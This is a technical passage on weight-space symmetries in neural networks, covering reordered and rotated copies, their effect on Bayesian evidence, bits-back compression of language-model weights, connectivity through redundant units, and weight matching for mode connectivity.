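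Continuous symmetries cause a different problem. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that the estimated evidence can depend on which equivalent copy training happens to find. Their example is the network f(x) = c relu(ax) with positive a, c and inputs. Rescaling (a, c) to (αa, c/α) changes both the sum of squares and the curvature of the loss. The method also chooses the precision λ of the Gaussian prior, the inverse of its variance, by maximizing the estimated evidence. The result is

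λ = [−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)] / 2,

where q = (αa)² + (c/α)², and κ is the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance.

With a = c = κ = 1, the balanced copy has q = 2 and λ = 0.41. At α = 2, q rises to 4.25, λ falls to 0.22, and the estimated evidence is about half as large. The true evidence is an average over all weight settings, so it can't depend on which copy is used. Pal and Rai avoid this dependence in the estimate by first moving every network to a standard copy, in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have a fixed balance, and fitting the Gaussian there. All rescaled versions of a network then get the same evidence and uncertainty in their predictions.

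Standard copies also help methods that sample many weight settings from the posterior. According to Zhao and colleagues, symmetry creates many peaks that represent the same function, which makes the posterior harder to explore. Mapping every sample to a standard copy makes it easier to see which samples represent different functions.

### Compressing a network by ignoring the choice of copy

A file of a network's weights uses some of its bits to specify which of the equivalent copies it contains, which the user doesn't need to know. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) works out how much space this wastes. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for a weight setting with probability P. If there are N equally likely copies and any of them will do, the set has probability NP, so −log₂ P − log₂ N bits should be enough. For GPT-2's reorderings,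 log₂ N is 380,576 bits, a possible saving of about 48 kilobytes in a file of 249 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

*Universal and Succinct Source Coding of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) saves bits by storing the connections as a graph with unlabeled units. With K layers of N units, counting the input and output layers, this saves about (K − 2) N log₂ N bits. The main term in log₂ N! is N log₂ N, so the saving is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to reorder the units within the hidden layers.

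Bits-back coding works for continuous symmetries as well as permutations. In the permutation case, suppose a sender has compressed part of a model into a string of bits and now wants to add one of GPT-2's hidden layers. The sender removes about 31,164 bits from the end of the string, uses them to choose one of the 3,072! orders of the layer's units, and stores the units in that order. The receiver compares the stored order with a standard one, such as sorting by first weight, to recover the 31,164 bits. The receiver then puts them back on the string, so the sender doesn't have to send them separately.

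*Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) describes the same approach for a network whose function doesn't change when its weight matrix is rotated. It traces the underlying argument to Hinton and Van Camp's 1993 work on the weights of Bayesian networks. The number of bits the code saves is the same log N that raises the evidence in the Bayesian calculation, apart from the base of the logarithm.

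He and colleagues applied bits-back coding to OPT and Llama 2 models compressed with SliceGPT. The coding uses the separate rotations that SliceGPT's extra matrices allow at each block. To make a rotation recoverable, they first rotate a matrix W that writes to the residual stream so that WᵀW is diagonal. After the sender applies a random rotation, the receiver can recover it from the eigenvectors of the new WᵀW, except for some signs, which the file stores separately. They also correct the largest rounding errors.

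Bits-back coding reduced the size of the models by another 3–5%. For example, SliceGPT alone made Llama 2 7B 9.4% smaller at its lightest setting. Adding bits-back coding raised this to 14.1%, while perplexity went from 6.86 to 6.98. The predicted saving from bits-back coding was about 10%, a gap that He and colleagues attribute mainly to the embedding and output matrices, which the prediction leaves out. But the prediction also treats all the weight matrices in a block as square, although the feed-forward matrices are much larger. With their actual sizes, the predicted saving is only 5–6%.

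Much of this saving offsets the space that SliceGPT adds. If SliceGPT keeps a fraction r of the d coordinates, its two extra matrices per block contain 2r²d² numbers, and bits-back coding saves the space taken by about half of them. The saving is smaller for an unmodified GPT-2, whose 580,608 rotation dimensions could save roughly 1.2 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 0.5% of the file. Using all the invertible maps in its attention heads, rather than only the rotations, could save about twice that, as long as the rounding errors remain harmless.

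Another approach is to choose the copy that a compression method handles best. *Permute, Quantize, and Fine-tune* (2020) looks for an order of the units that makes groups of weights easier to approximate with a small set of shared values. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) searches for copies of language models that become smaller under Zstandard, a general-purpose compression program. The search reorders hidden units, rescales them by powers of two, and changes the coordinates of values and outputs. It accepts only changes that leave the model's outputs exactly the same in tests with the stored, rounded weights.

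For SmolLM2-135M, the search saved 14,416 bytes out of 208.5 million, or 0.007%. Optimizing parts of the model separately had seemed to save 67,971 bytes, but compressing the whole file together reduced that saving to 6,194. The saving also depended on the compression program, falling to about 6,100 bytes with gzip and 300 with ZipNN, which is designed for network weights. The order of the hidden units accounts for about 53,000 bytes, which bits-back coding could in principle recover.

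Koike-Akino saved far more space by allowing small changes to the function. On the 360-million-weight version of SmolLM2, rounding some weights and setting others to zero reduced the compressed size by up to 23.4%. The average KL divergence between the original and changed models' next-token predictions was then about 0.009 on held-out text. Weight settings that give nearly the same predictions therefore allow much more compression than exact copies do.

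## When redundant units join the copies together

In a tanh network with one hidden layer that needs all of its units, Sussmann's theorem implies that the reordered and sign-flipped copies are isolated points, so no continuous path of equivalent settings connects them. If the layer has even one unit more than its function needs, the weight setting is reducible, and the equivalent settings are no longer isolated. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias can divide their outgoing weights in any way that preserves the sum. A unit with zero outgoing weights contributes nothing, so its incoming weights can take any values.

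We can alternate between these two freedoms to swap a pair of units without ever changing the function. The table shows this swap for the earlier network f(x) = 2 relu(x) + 3 relu(−x), with an added third unit whose weights are zero.

| Step | Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | (1, −1, 0) | (2, 3, 0) |
| 1 | Set unit 3's incoming weight to that of unit 1 | (1, −1, 1) | (2, 3, 0) |
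| 2 | Shift unit 1's outgoing weight to unit 3 | (1, −1, 1) | (0, 3, 2) |
| 3 | Set unit 1's incoming weight to that of unit 2 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 3, 2) |
| 4 | Shift unit 2's outgoing weight to unit 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (3, 0, 2) |
| 5 | Set unit 2's incoming weight to that of unit 3 | (−1, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 2) |
| 6 | Shift unit 3's outgoing weight to unit 2 | (−1, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 0) |
| 7 | Return unit 3's incoming weight to zero | (−1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |

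Each step follows a straight line along which the function stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on the activation, so the path also exists for GELU and SwiGLU layers. A spare attention head, with W_O = 0, works the same way. We can set its query, key and value matrices equal to those of another head, then gradually transfer that head's output matrix to the spare head.

The path has corners, though. The straight line between its two ends still has a barrier, because the average of the two settings outputs zero for every input. Two settings can therefore lie in one connected set of equivalent settings without having linear mode connectivity.

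### From r! points to one connected set

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), Şimşek, Ged and colleagues start from a minimal network, the narrowest that reaches zero loss. They assume that it does so at only one weight setting, up to reordering of its r hidden units, which gives r! isolated minima. They then prove that adding one unit joins these minima into a single connected set. In a network with several hidden layers, one extra unit per layer is enough.

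The connected set consists of flat pieces, and T(r, m) is the number of pieces when a layer of m units computes a function that needs only r. For T(2, 3), call the two necessary units A and B. If the third unit has no outgoing weights, the three units can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways. Otherwise the third unit duplicates A or B, and the units A, A, B and A, B, B each have three distinct orders. So T(2, 3) = 6 + 3 + 3 = 12.

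These twelve pieces form a ring. For example, (A, B, B) touches (A, B, spare) and (A, spare, B), the two pieces in which one of the B's has lost its outgoing weight. The swap in the table leads from (A, B, spare) to (B, A, spare), which is on the opposite side of the ring.

With three necessary units and one extra, there are 4! = 24 pieces with a spare unit and 3 × 4!/2 = 36 with a duplicate, so T(3, 4) = 60. In general, a single extra unit gives

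(r + 1)! + r(r + 1)!/2 = (r + 2)!/2

pieces. For a GPT-2 layer whose function needs 3,071 of the 3,072 units, this is about 1,500 times the 3,072! copies of a layer with no redundancy. There are more pieces than there were copies, but they now form one connected set.

This set doesn't always contain every zero-loss setting. Şimşek and colleagues prove that it does if the data cover all possible inputs and the activation meets certain conditions, one of which is that its value at zero is nonzero. GELU fails that condition, and the sigmoid fails another. With a finite training set, even a wide ReLU network can have isolated minima, and Şimşek and colleagues cite an example by Kuditipudi and colleagues.

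### Crossing over when every unit is needed

If a network has no spare unit, merging two of its units creates one, but this usually raises the loss. In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) built paths between reordered copies this way. They moved the incoming weights of two units closer together in small steps and minimized the loss over all the other weights after each step. Once the incoming weights are equal, the network can't reach a lower loss than a network with one fewer unit. The two units can then be swapped without changing the loss, and the path retraces its steps with the units exchanged.

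The gradient is zero at the merging point, which is either a local minimum or a saddle with at most one downward direction. The point lies on a plateau, because the merged units can divide their outgoing weights in any proportion. One of them can therefore serve as the spare unit in the table, so the layer can be reordered in every possible way without raising the loss further. All m! copies of a layer with m units are therefore connected by paths whose loss never exceeds the maximum on the lowest path to a merging point. That maximum is often at the merging point itself, but Brea and colleagues could not guarantee this.

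The loss at the saddle depends on which units merge. In their example with five hidden units, merging units 1 and 3 gave the same loss as merging units 3 and 4, but merging units 2 and 5 gave a higher loss. They also found such saddles in a deeper network trained on handwritten digits.

These plateaus outnumber the minima. Each solution with m − 1 units appears in a layer of m units as (m − 1) × m!/2 plateaus, because any of its units can be the doubled one. A layer of five units therefore has 240 plateaus for each four-unit solution, compared with 120 copies of each five-unit minimum. Şimşek and colleagues show that such saddles outnumber the pieces of the zero-loss set when a wide layer has only a few extra units, but are outnumbered by them when it has many. In their experiments on data generated by a network with four hidden units, networks with five units reached zero loss from only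 some of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 units did so consistently.

### Seven segments are enough if half the units are spare

A path has to move the other units one at a time when there is only one spare unit, but it can move many at once when there are more. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, proves that a path of straight segments joins any two functionally equivalent reducible settings of a tanh network with one hidden layer. Every setting on the path computes the same function. If the function needs at most half of the units, seven segments are enough, however wide the layer is.

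The first segment moves all outgoing weight off the redundant units. The second and third move necessary units out of the way into spare places, by changing incoming weights and then shifting outgoing weights, as in the table. The fourth and fifth move them into the places they occupy in the target setting. The last two give the redundant units their final weights. These moves can also flip signs, because a spare tanh unit can take the negative of another unit's incoming weights and then the negative of that unit's outgoing weights.

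### Redundancy favors some functions over others

The number of copies cancels when we compare two generic functions, but not when one function can be computed with fewer units, because the weight settings that compute it form a set of higher dimension. In a GPT-2 layer, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its 768 incoming weights and its bias can take any value without changing the function, so each such unit adds 769 dimensions.

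The dimension isn't all that matters, because the loss rises unusually slowly where several pieces of the set meet. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, captures both effects in one exponent. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version of it for the neighborhood of a single minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

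V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c is a constant and k is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For an ordinary quadratic bowl in N dimensions, λ = N/2 and k = 1. A smaller λ means that more volume remains as the tolerance gets tighter.

A single tanh unit, f(x) = a tanh(wx), is enough to show the effect of redundancy. If the target is 2 tanh(3x), the loss is zero only at (a, w) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3). Each of these lies at the bottom of a two-dimensional bowl, so λ = 1. If the target is zero, the unit is redundant, and the loss is zero wherever a = 0 or w = 0. Near the origin the loss is proportional to a²w². Taking it to be exactly a²w², it is below ε when |aw| < √ε, and within the square where |a| and |w| are at most 1 this region has area

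4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and k = 2. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, this area shrinks from 0.224 to 0.032, a factor of 7, while the area of a bowl shrinks by a factor of 100.

The same exponent, λ, appears in the Bayesian evidence. With n training examples, a region's log evidence is approximately −nL − λ log n, where L is the region's minimum training loss. If two solutions fit equally well and their exponents differ by 1/2, the one with the smaller exponent has about √n times as much evidence, or 1,000 times as much for a million examples. The number of reordered copies multiplies the evidence by a factor that doesn't grow with n.

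Continuous symmetries also lower λ, by half the dimension of the orbit, but this reduction is the same for all generic weight settings. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of variables don't affect λ, so every setting in an orbit has the same λ. In Pal and Rai's example, by contrast, the Gaussian estimates of evidence depended on which copy training had found.

The exponent λ is known exactly for only a few kinds of network, including linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without activations in between. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights around a trained setting and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Their estimates matched the exact values for linear networks with up to 100 million weights. In the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates of λ and higher test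 accuracy. We would expect this if training favored solutions with more volume, but it doesn't show that the extra volume improved accuracy. Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, and λ describes only the limit of small tolerances. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure volume at a fixed tolerance, where the constant c matters too.

### Trained networks are rarely exactly reducible

One objection is that exactly reducible settings have no volume, so a random draw lands on one with probability zero. And Şimşek and colleagues prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps never makes two different units identical in finite time, although it can bring them ever closer.

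But networks close to a reducible setting have nearly the same freedom. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, suppose the target is 0.01x and the loss is (ab − 0.01)². The zero-loss settings form two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between them passes through ab = 0, where the loss is 0.0001. If we count settings with loss below 0.00005 as solutions, there are two regions, and if we allow 0.0002, there is one. The number of solutions therefore depends on the tolerance, and the copies join at a low tolerance when a unit contributes little.

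Duplicates don't have to be exact either. Suppose two identical units have equal outgoing weights, and we shift their incoming weights by δ in opposite directions. The changes proportional to δ cancel, so the output changes only in proportion to δ². Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, confirmed this in small networks built to contain duplicates. The squared error then grows as δ⁴, so halving the separation makes the squared error 16 times smaller.

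Closeness to a reducible setting is hard to measure exactly. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) defines the proximate rank of a weight setting as the smallest number of units that suffices after changing each weight by at most ε. Deciding whether this rank is below a given number is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for all cases and probably none exists. A simple greedy algorithm still gives an upper bound by dropping units with tiny weights and grouping units with similar weights.

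That paper left open how close trained networks come to reducible settings. Farrugia-Roberts cites work by Casper and colleagues, who found many units with weak or correlated outputs and could remove or merge them with little effect on performance. This suggests that trained networks may be near reducible settings, but a network can be compressible without being near one. Compression often has to preserve the outputs only on typical inputs, and very different weights can compute similar functions.

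Experiments give mixed evidence on whether training gets close to reducible settings. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks with ten hidden units on data generated by a network with four, using an activation function chosen to meet the conditions of their theorem. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the four original units or part of a group whose outgoing weights summed to zero. Training can therefore come extremely close to reducible settings when a narrower network fits the data perfectly.

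In a similar experiment with weight decay, Shirodkar found that AdamW drove the incoming and outgoing weights of spare units to zero only when the targets were noise-free. With noisy targets, the spare units fitted the noise instead. SGD eliminated the spare units at every noise level. The AdamW result matters for language models because they are usually trained with AdamW on text that no model predicts perfectly.

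Larger models also differed in how much redundancy they had. Shirodkar found no dead units in a fine-tuned version of the vision transformer DINOv2. The weakest unit in each block had weights at least about half as large as the median. A smaller vision transformer, trained from scratch with GELU and weight decay, had 14 redundant directions in one block of 1,024 hidden units, and 100 when the weight decay was doubled. With squared ReLU instead of GELU, the counts were only 4 and 2, respectively. Some of these directions mixed several units, so checking one unit at a time could miss them.

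Approximate redundancy can be enough for low-loss paths to exist. According to Şimşek and colleagues, Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that if one can drop half of a ReLU network's units without raising the loss much, paths made of straight segments connect its minima with little rise in loss.

### Low-rank query-key products

An attention head is redundant in a similar way if its query-key product has rank s below d_h. Among the equivalent weights, there are then some in which one of the head's d_h coordinates has zero key weights, so that its query weights can take any values. Ignoring biases and rotary positions, the pairs of query and key matrices with the same product form a set of dimension

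d(d_h − s) + (d_h + s)²/4,

rounded down. At full rank this is d_h², the dimension of the invertible maps. For a head of the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768 and d_h = 64, it is 4,096 at full rank, 4,800 at rank 63 and 26,880 at rank 32.

A spare coordinate also joins separate pieces of the set. At full rank, the set has two pieces, one for each sign of the invertible map's determinant. If the spare coordinate's key weights are zero, we can shrink its query weights to zero and bring them back with the opposite sign. In the two-weight network, the smallest example, the settings with ab = 6 form two separate branches, while those with ab = 0 form a connected cross.

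The 704 dimensions gained by going from rank 64 to rank 63 lower λ by 352 if the loss responds to every change in the product. Heads with lower-rank products therefore have more volume at small tolerances. With rotary positions on all coordinates, the condition for redundancy is stricter, because a whole pair of coordinates must have zero query weights or zero key weights. If the key weights are zero, all 2d query weights of that pair are free.

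Trained query-key products are unlikely to have exactly reduced rank, since almost any small change to the weights restores full rank. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay significantly lowers their rank, so many of the singular values must be small. Removing a singular value σ changes the score between positions i and j by at most σ|x_i||x_j|/√d_h. With the normalization gains multiplied into the weight matrices, the vectors in the smallest GPT-2 have length at most about √768, so the bound is 96σ. Removing a singular value of 0.001 therefore changes a score by at most about 0.1, and the barrier to reversing the sign of its coordinate is correspondingly small.

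Whole heads could also be redundant, but Shirodkar found no clean example of a single dead head. In the models tested, the redundancy appeared only as low rank in the attention block's weights.

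## How far apart equivalent weight settings lie

Equivalent copies of a network may be far apart even when paths through redundant units can join them. The distance between two weight settings is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. To compare layers of different sizes, we divide this distance by the norm of the weights, which is their distance from zero.

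### Distances between copies of one network

A rotation can move a weight setting by as small a distance as we like. If we rotate the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) together by an angle φ, their four weights move a distance of 2 sin(φ/2) √15. The distance is 0.07 for one degree and 7.75 for a half turn, which is twice the norm of the weights.

Any reordering that changes the weights moves them by at least some minimum distance. In a GPT-2 layer with 3,072 hidden units and random weights, all units have about the same squared norm s and are nearly orthogonal to one another. Swapping two units changes the weights of each by a squared distance of 2s, so the layer moves by 2√s. The layer's norm is √(3,072 s), so the relative distance is 2/√3,072, or 3.6%. Swapping the two most similar units would reduce this only to about 3.3%. Swapping two coordinates of the residual stream moves the whole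 model by about 2/√768, or 7.2% of its norm. This effect is larger because every weight matrix in the model uses those coordinates.

A random reordering of a layer's units leaves only one unit in place on average, so it moves the layer by about √2, or 1.41, times its norm. Two layers with unrelated random weights of the same size are equally far apart, so a typical reordered copy of a layer is as far from the original as an unrelated layer. To stay within one norm of the original, a reordering has to leave about half the units in place, and fewer than one in 10^4,200 reorderings do.

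### The straight line between two copies

Averaging the weights of two equivalent networks can destroy the function they compute. For example, the hidden units of 2 relu(x) + 3 relu(−x) can be ordered in two ways, and averaging the weights of the two orderings gives a network that outputs zero for every input. A fraction t of the way from one ordering to the other, the incoming weights are (1 − 2t, 2t − 1) and the outgoing weights are (2 + t, 3 − t). The output at x = 1 falls from 2 at t = 0 to 1.125 at t = 1/4 and zero at t = 1/2, then rises back to 2 at t = 1.

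The same thing can happen in an attention head. Multiplying all the query and key weights by −1 leaves the attention scores unchanged. Halfway between the original and negated weights, the query and key matrices are both zero. All the scores are then zero, so the head attends equally to every unmasked position.

Smaller rotations do less damage. If R turns every pair of coordinates by the same angle φ, the query-key product at the midpoint is

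W_Q (I + R)(I + R)ᵀ W_Kᵀ / 4 = cos²(φ/2) W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Averaging the weights with a copy rotated by a quarter turn therefore halves the scores. In the two-dimensional example, the rotation takes (1, 2) and (3, 1) to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3). The averages are (−0.5, 1.5) and (1, 2), and their score is 2.5 instead of 5. With a turn of 10 degrees, averaging lowers the scores by less than 1%. The function stays exactly the same along the arc that the rotation follows, but the straight line between the two settings passes inside that arc, where the weights are smaller.

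Two equivalent weight settings can be far apart with no barrier between them. GPT-2's key biases have no effect on the function it computes, so adding 1,000 to one of them gives an equivalent setting at a distance of 1,000. Every point on the straight line between the two settings also computes the same function.

### Defining the distance to a different network

The aligned distance between two different networks is the smallest distance between any copy of one and any copy of the other. We need to restrict which copies count, because some symmetries rescale the weights. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, for example, the settings (a, b) = (c, 1/c) and (c, 2/c) compute x and 2x, but the distance between them is 1/c, which we can make as small as we like by increasing c.

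The problem is just as severe for an RMSNorm model with learned gains and separate embeddings, such as Llama 3 8B. If we neglect the tiny constant in the normalization formula, any two weight settings with nonzero gains have equivalent copies that are arbitrarily close together. To construct them, we set every gain in both models to the same large number and shrink the reading matrices to compensate. Because of normalization, we can also shrink all the writing matrices by a common factor. The gains then agree, and all the other weights are close to zero.

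We therefore fix the scales first, for example by multiplying the gains into the reading matrices and balancing queries against keys. After that we allow only reorderings, sign flips and rotations, all of which preserve length. If a and b are the weights of the two networks and g is one of these symmetries,

‖a − gb‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2⟨a, gb⟩.

The first two terms don't depend on g, so the nearest copy is the one with the largest inner product ⟨a, gb⟩. If both networks have the same norm and the cosine between their weights is c, the distance between them is √(2(1 − c)) times that norm. Raising the cosine from 0 to 0.1 shortens the distance by only 5%, and halving it requires a cosine of 0.75.

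### Weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues introduced weight matching to search for the nearest reordered copy. For a single hidden layer, let the vector a_i contain the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights of unit i in network A, and let b_j contain the same for unit j in network B. Weight matching pairs the units of A one-to-one with the units of B to maximize the sum of the inner products a_i · b_j over all pairs.

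Suppose A is the network 2 relu(x) + 3 relu(−x), whose units have incoming and outgoing weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3). Let B have units (−1.1, 2.9) and (0.9, 2.2). The inner products are:

| | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, unit 1 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| A, unit 2 | 9.8 | 5.7 |

Keeping B's order gives a total of 4.7 + 5.7 = 10.4, while swapping its units gives 5.3 + 9.8 = 15.1. The swap reduces the distance between the networks from 3.08 to 0.26.

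With more units, finding the best order is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs. A GPT-2 layer has 3,072! possible orders, too many to try, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of units.

Networks with two or more consecutive hidden layers are harder to match. Reordering one layer shuffles the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the orders chosen for its neighbors. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders for all the layers together is NP-hard, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total within a constant factor of the best unless P = NP. Their algorithm visits the layers in random order, solves the assignment problem for one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeats until no order changes. It usually finishes within seconds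 or minutes, but it may miss the nearest copy.

In a transformer, the residual stream separates the feed-forward blocks from one another. Once we fix the stream's coordinates, matching the hidden units within each block is a single assignment problem that can be solved exactly.

The best rotation between two attention heads also has an exact solution. We want the rotation R that minimizes

‖W_Q^A − W_Q^B R‖² + ‖W_K^A − W_K^B R‖².

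Expanding the squares shows that this is the same as maximizing tr(RᵀM), where

M = (W_Q^B)ᵀ W_Q^A + (W_K^B)ᵀ W_K^A

is a d_h × d_h matrix. Its singular value decomposition is M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative singular values. Then tr(RᵀM) = tr(Σ VᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is itself a rotation, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is at most the sum of the singular values. It reaches this maximum when VᵀRᵀU is the identity, which means R = UVᵀ. Zhang and colleagues use this solution for queries and keys, and the same method for values and outputs.

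For a whole transformer, Li and Shen describe a procedure adapted from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*:

1. Fit one rotation and one scale to the residual stream, using a singular value decomposition. The token embeddings are a convenient starting point, because corresponding rows stand for the same token in both models.
2. Compare heads by their query-key and value-output products, which don't depend on the maps inside each head, and pair the heads by solving an assignment problem.
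3. Fit the query-key and value-output maps within each pair of heads.
4. Match the hidden units in each feed-forward block.

The best choice at each step depends on the choices at the other steps, so one can repeat the steps. None of them uses the loss, so a loss barrier can remain between the matched models.

### Estimates for unrelated weights

Matching always reduces the distance between two networks somewhat, even if they have nothing in common. To judge a measured reduction, we need to know how much would occur by chance. The following estimates assume that all the weights of both networks are independent draws from the same normal distribution.

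Suppose a layer has W weights and we compare it with N reordered copies of an unrelated layer. For any one copy, the cosine is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√W. The largest of N such values is, on average, at most about

√(2 ln N / W).

This limit holds even though the copies aren't independent. For n hidden units with D weights each, N = n! and W = nD. Since ln n! is about n(ln n − 1), the limit becomes √(2(ln n − 1)/D), which is close to √(2 ln n / D) when n is large. A GPT-2 layer has n = 3,072 and D = 1,536, excluding biases, and both formulas give a cosine of about 0.10. The best of all 3,072! orders therefore shortens the distance by only about 5%.

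The number of copies has little effect on the distance because the reduction depends on the square root of that number's logarithm. Halving the distance to an unrelated layer would take at least 10^576,000 copies, but reordering provides only about 10^9,381. The reduction is smaller in wider transformers because D grows in proportion to n. For a GPT-3 layer, with 49,152 hidden units, the estimated reduction is 1.4%.

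Rotations do somewhat better within an attention head. Each entry of M is a sum of 2 × 768 = 1,536 products of unrelated weights, so M resembles a 64 × 64 matrix of independent normal variables. The average singular value of such a matrix is about 8/(3π) times the square root of its width times the standard deviation of its entries. This gives a cosine of

(8/(3π)) √(64/1,536) ≈ 0.17,

which shortens the distance by about 9%. The estimate for values and outputs is the same.

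Rotary positions would remove most of this reduction for queries and keys, because they allow only rotations within pairs of coordinates, the symmetry that Tran, Bui and colleagues identified. For a head of the same size with rotary positions on all coordinates, choosing the best angle for each pair gives a cosine of about 0.02 and shortens the distance by about 1%.

Together, the reorderings and rotations would bring two unrelated weight settings of the smallest GPT-2 only about 4% closer. The embeddings make up almost a third of the weights, and reordering the residual coordinates barely helps match them.

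### Width and the dimension of the weights

Wider layers are easier to match if the number of weights per unit stays fixed. The units of a layer are then like points scattered in a space of fixed dimension, and adding more points shrinks the gaps between them. In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023) worked out how fast the gaps shrink by treating matching as the problem of moving one set of points onto another over the least total distance.

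Suppose two layers each have m units, with incoming weights drawn independently from the same distribution in n dimensions. The theorem compares the two layers' responses to the same inputs, before the activation. Even with the best reordering, the mean squared difference shrinks no faster than

(1/m)^(2/n).

Doubling the width can halve the difference when n = 2, but when n = 768, halving it would require at least 2^384 (about 10^115) times as many units. For the smallest GPT-2, with m = 3,072, the factor (1/m)^(2/n) is 0.98, so the layer is far too narrow for its width to reduce the difference much.

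With several hidden layers, the required width compounds because each layer's width sets the input dimension of the next. Ferbach and colleagues find that the width sufficient for an error of ε grows like 1/ε raised to the power of the previous layer's required width. They acknowledge that this seems excessive compared with the widths of real networks.

Training could reduce the requirement by concentrating the weights near a subspace with fewer dimensions. If the units' weights vary mainly in k directions, k replaces n in the exponent until the layer becomes extremely wide. Ferbach and colleagues tested the role of dimension by using SGD to train networks with three hidden layers of 512 units on handwritten digits. They compared matching units by weights, by activations, and by weights with extra emphasis on directions common in the layer's inputs. The barrier after matching was generally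 lower when the effective dimension was lower, although this pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate. The pattern was also less clear with Adam, but the paper doesn't report those results.

The theory also assumes that the units in a layer are independent. This holds at random initialization, and approximately for very wide networks with one hidden layer trained by SGD in small steps. For two of these trained networks, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the units of one can be reordered so that outputs along the straight line between their weights stay close to a blend of the two networks' outputs. In deep trained networks, later layers adapt to earlier ones, so independence is much harder to justify.

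### Distances between trained networks

*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measured how much reordering shortens the distance between independently trained image classifiers. The fully connected networks had three hidden layers of 512 units. VGG11 was 4 times its usual width, and ResNet20 was 16 times its usual width. Each figure in the table is an average over five pairs.

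| Network | Images | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 174.2 | 126.8 | 27.2% |

The fully connected networks have about 930,000 weights and (512!)³ reorderings. For unrelated normal weights, the limit above gives a reduction of at most about 7%, so the measured 18–20% suggests that independently trained networks share some structure. However, the limit applies to weights with equal variance. If a few large weights account for most of the norm, the effective number of weights is smaller and a larger reduction can occur by chance.

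Even after matching, all these networks are far apart. Yet for the first four rows, the loss at the midpoint was close to the loss at the ends, or below it. Ito and colleagues checked whether closeness could explain this. If two networks are close enough, the slope and curvature of the loss at each end should predict the loss between them. For ResNet20, this calculation predicted that the loss would rise by 7.5 at the midpoint, but it rose by only 0.17. For VGG11, the predicted rise was 3.0 and the actual rise was 0.04.

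By contrast, the distance between the two ResNet50 networks fell the most, but their average classified only 40% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with about 76% for the originals. A larger reduction in distance therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate averaged network across architectures.

Some copies at a typical distance have a low barrier between them, so minimizing distance is only one way to find such copies. Ito and colleagues also searched for reorderings that directly minimize the loss at the midpoint, using a version of the straight-through estimator, another method from Ainsworth and colleagues. At the midpoint, the loss rose by only 0.06 on VGG11 and 0.12 on ResNet20, while the distances between the networks changed by no more than 0.1%.

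### Why a small reduction can matter

Ito and colleagues use the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix to explain why weight matching works. For column-vector inputs, the decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of terms s_i u_i v_iᵀ. Each term takes the input's component along the direction v_i, multiplies it by the singular value s_i, and outputs the result along the direction u_i. Reordering units changes these directions but not the singular values. In the hidden layers of ten networks trained from different random seeds, the singular values were almost identical, so the networks differed mainly in the directions u_i and v_i.

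In these terms, weight matching maximizes

Σ_ij s_i^A s_j^B (u_i^A · P u_j^B)(v_i^A · P′ v_j^B),

summed over the layers, where P reorders a layer's outputs and P′ its inputs. The parts with large singular values count most, so matching aligns them first. Aligning them may barely change the distance. Suppose two matrices each have one singular value of 10 and 900 singular values of 1, and all their directions are unrelated. The distance between them is √2,000, or 44.7. Aligning only the leading part reduces it to √1,800, or 42.4, a fall of 5%. But the two matrices now give the same output for any input that points in the leading direction.

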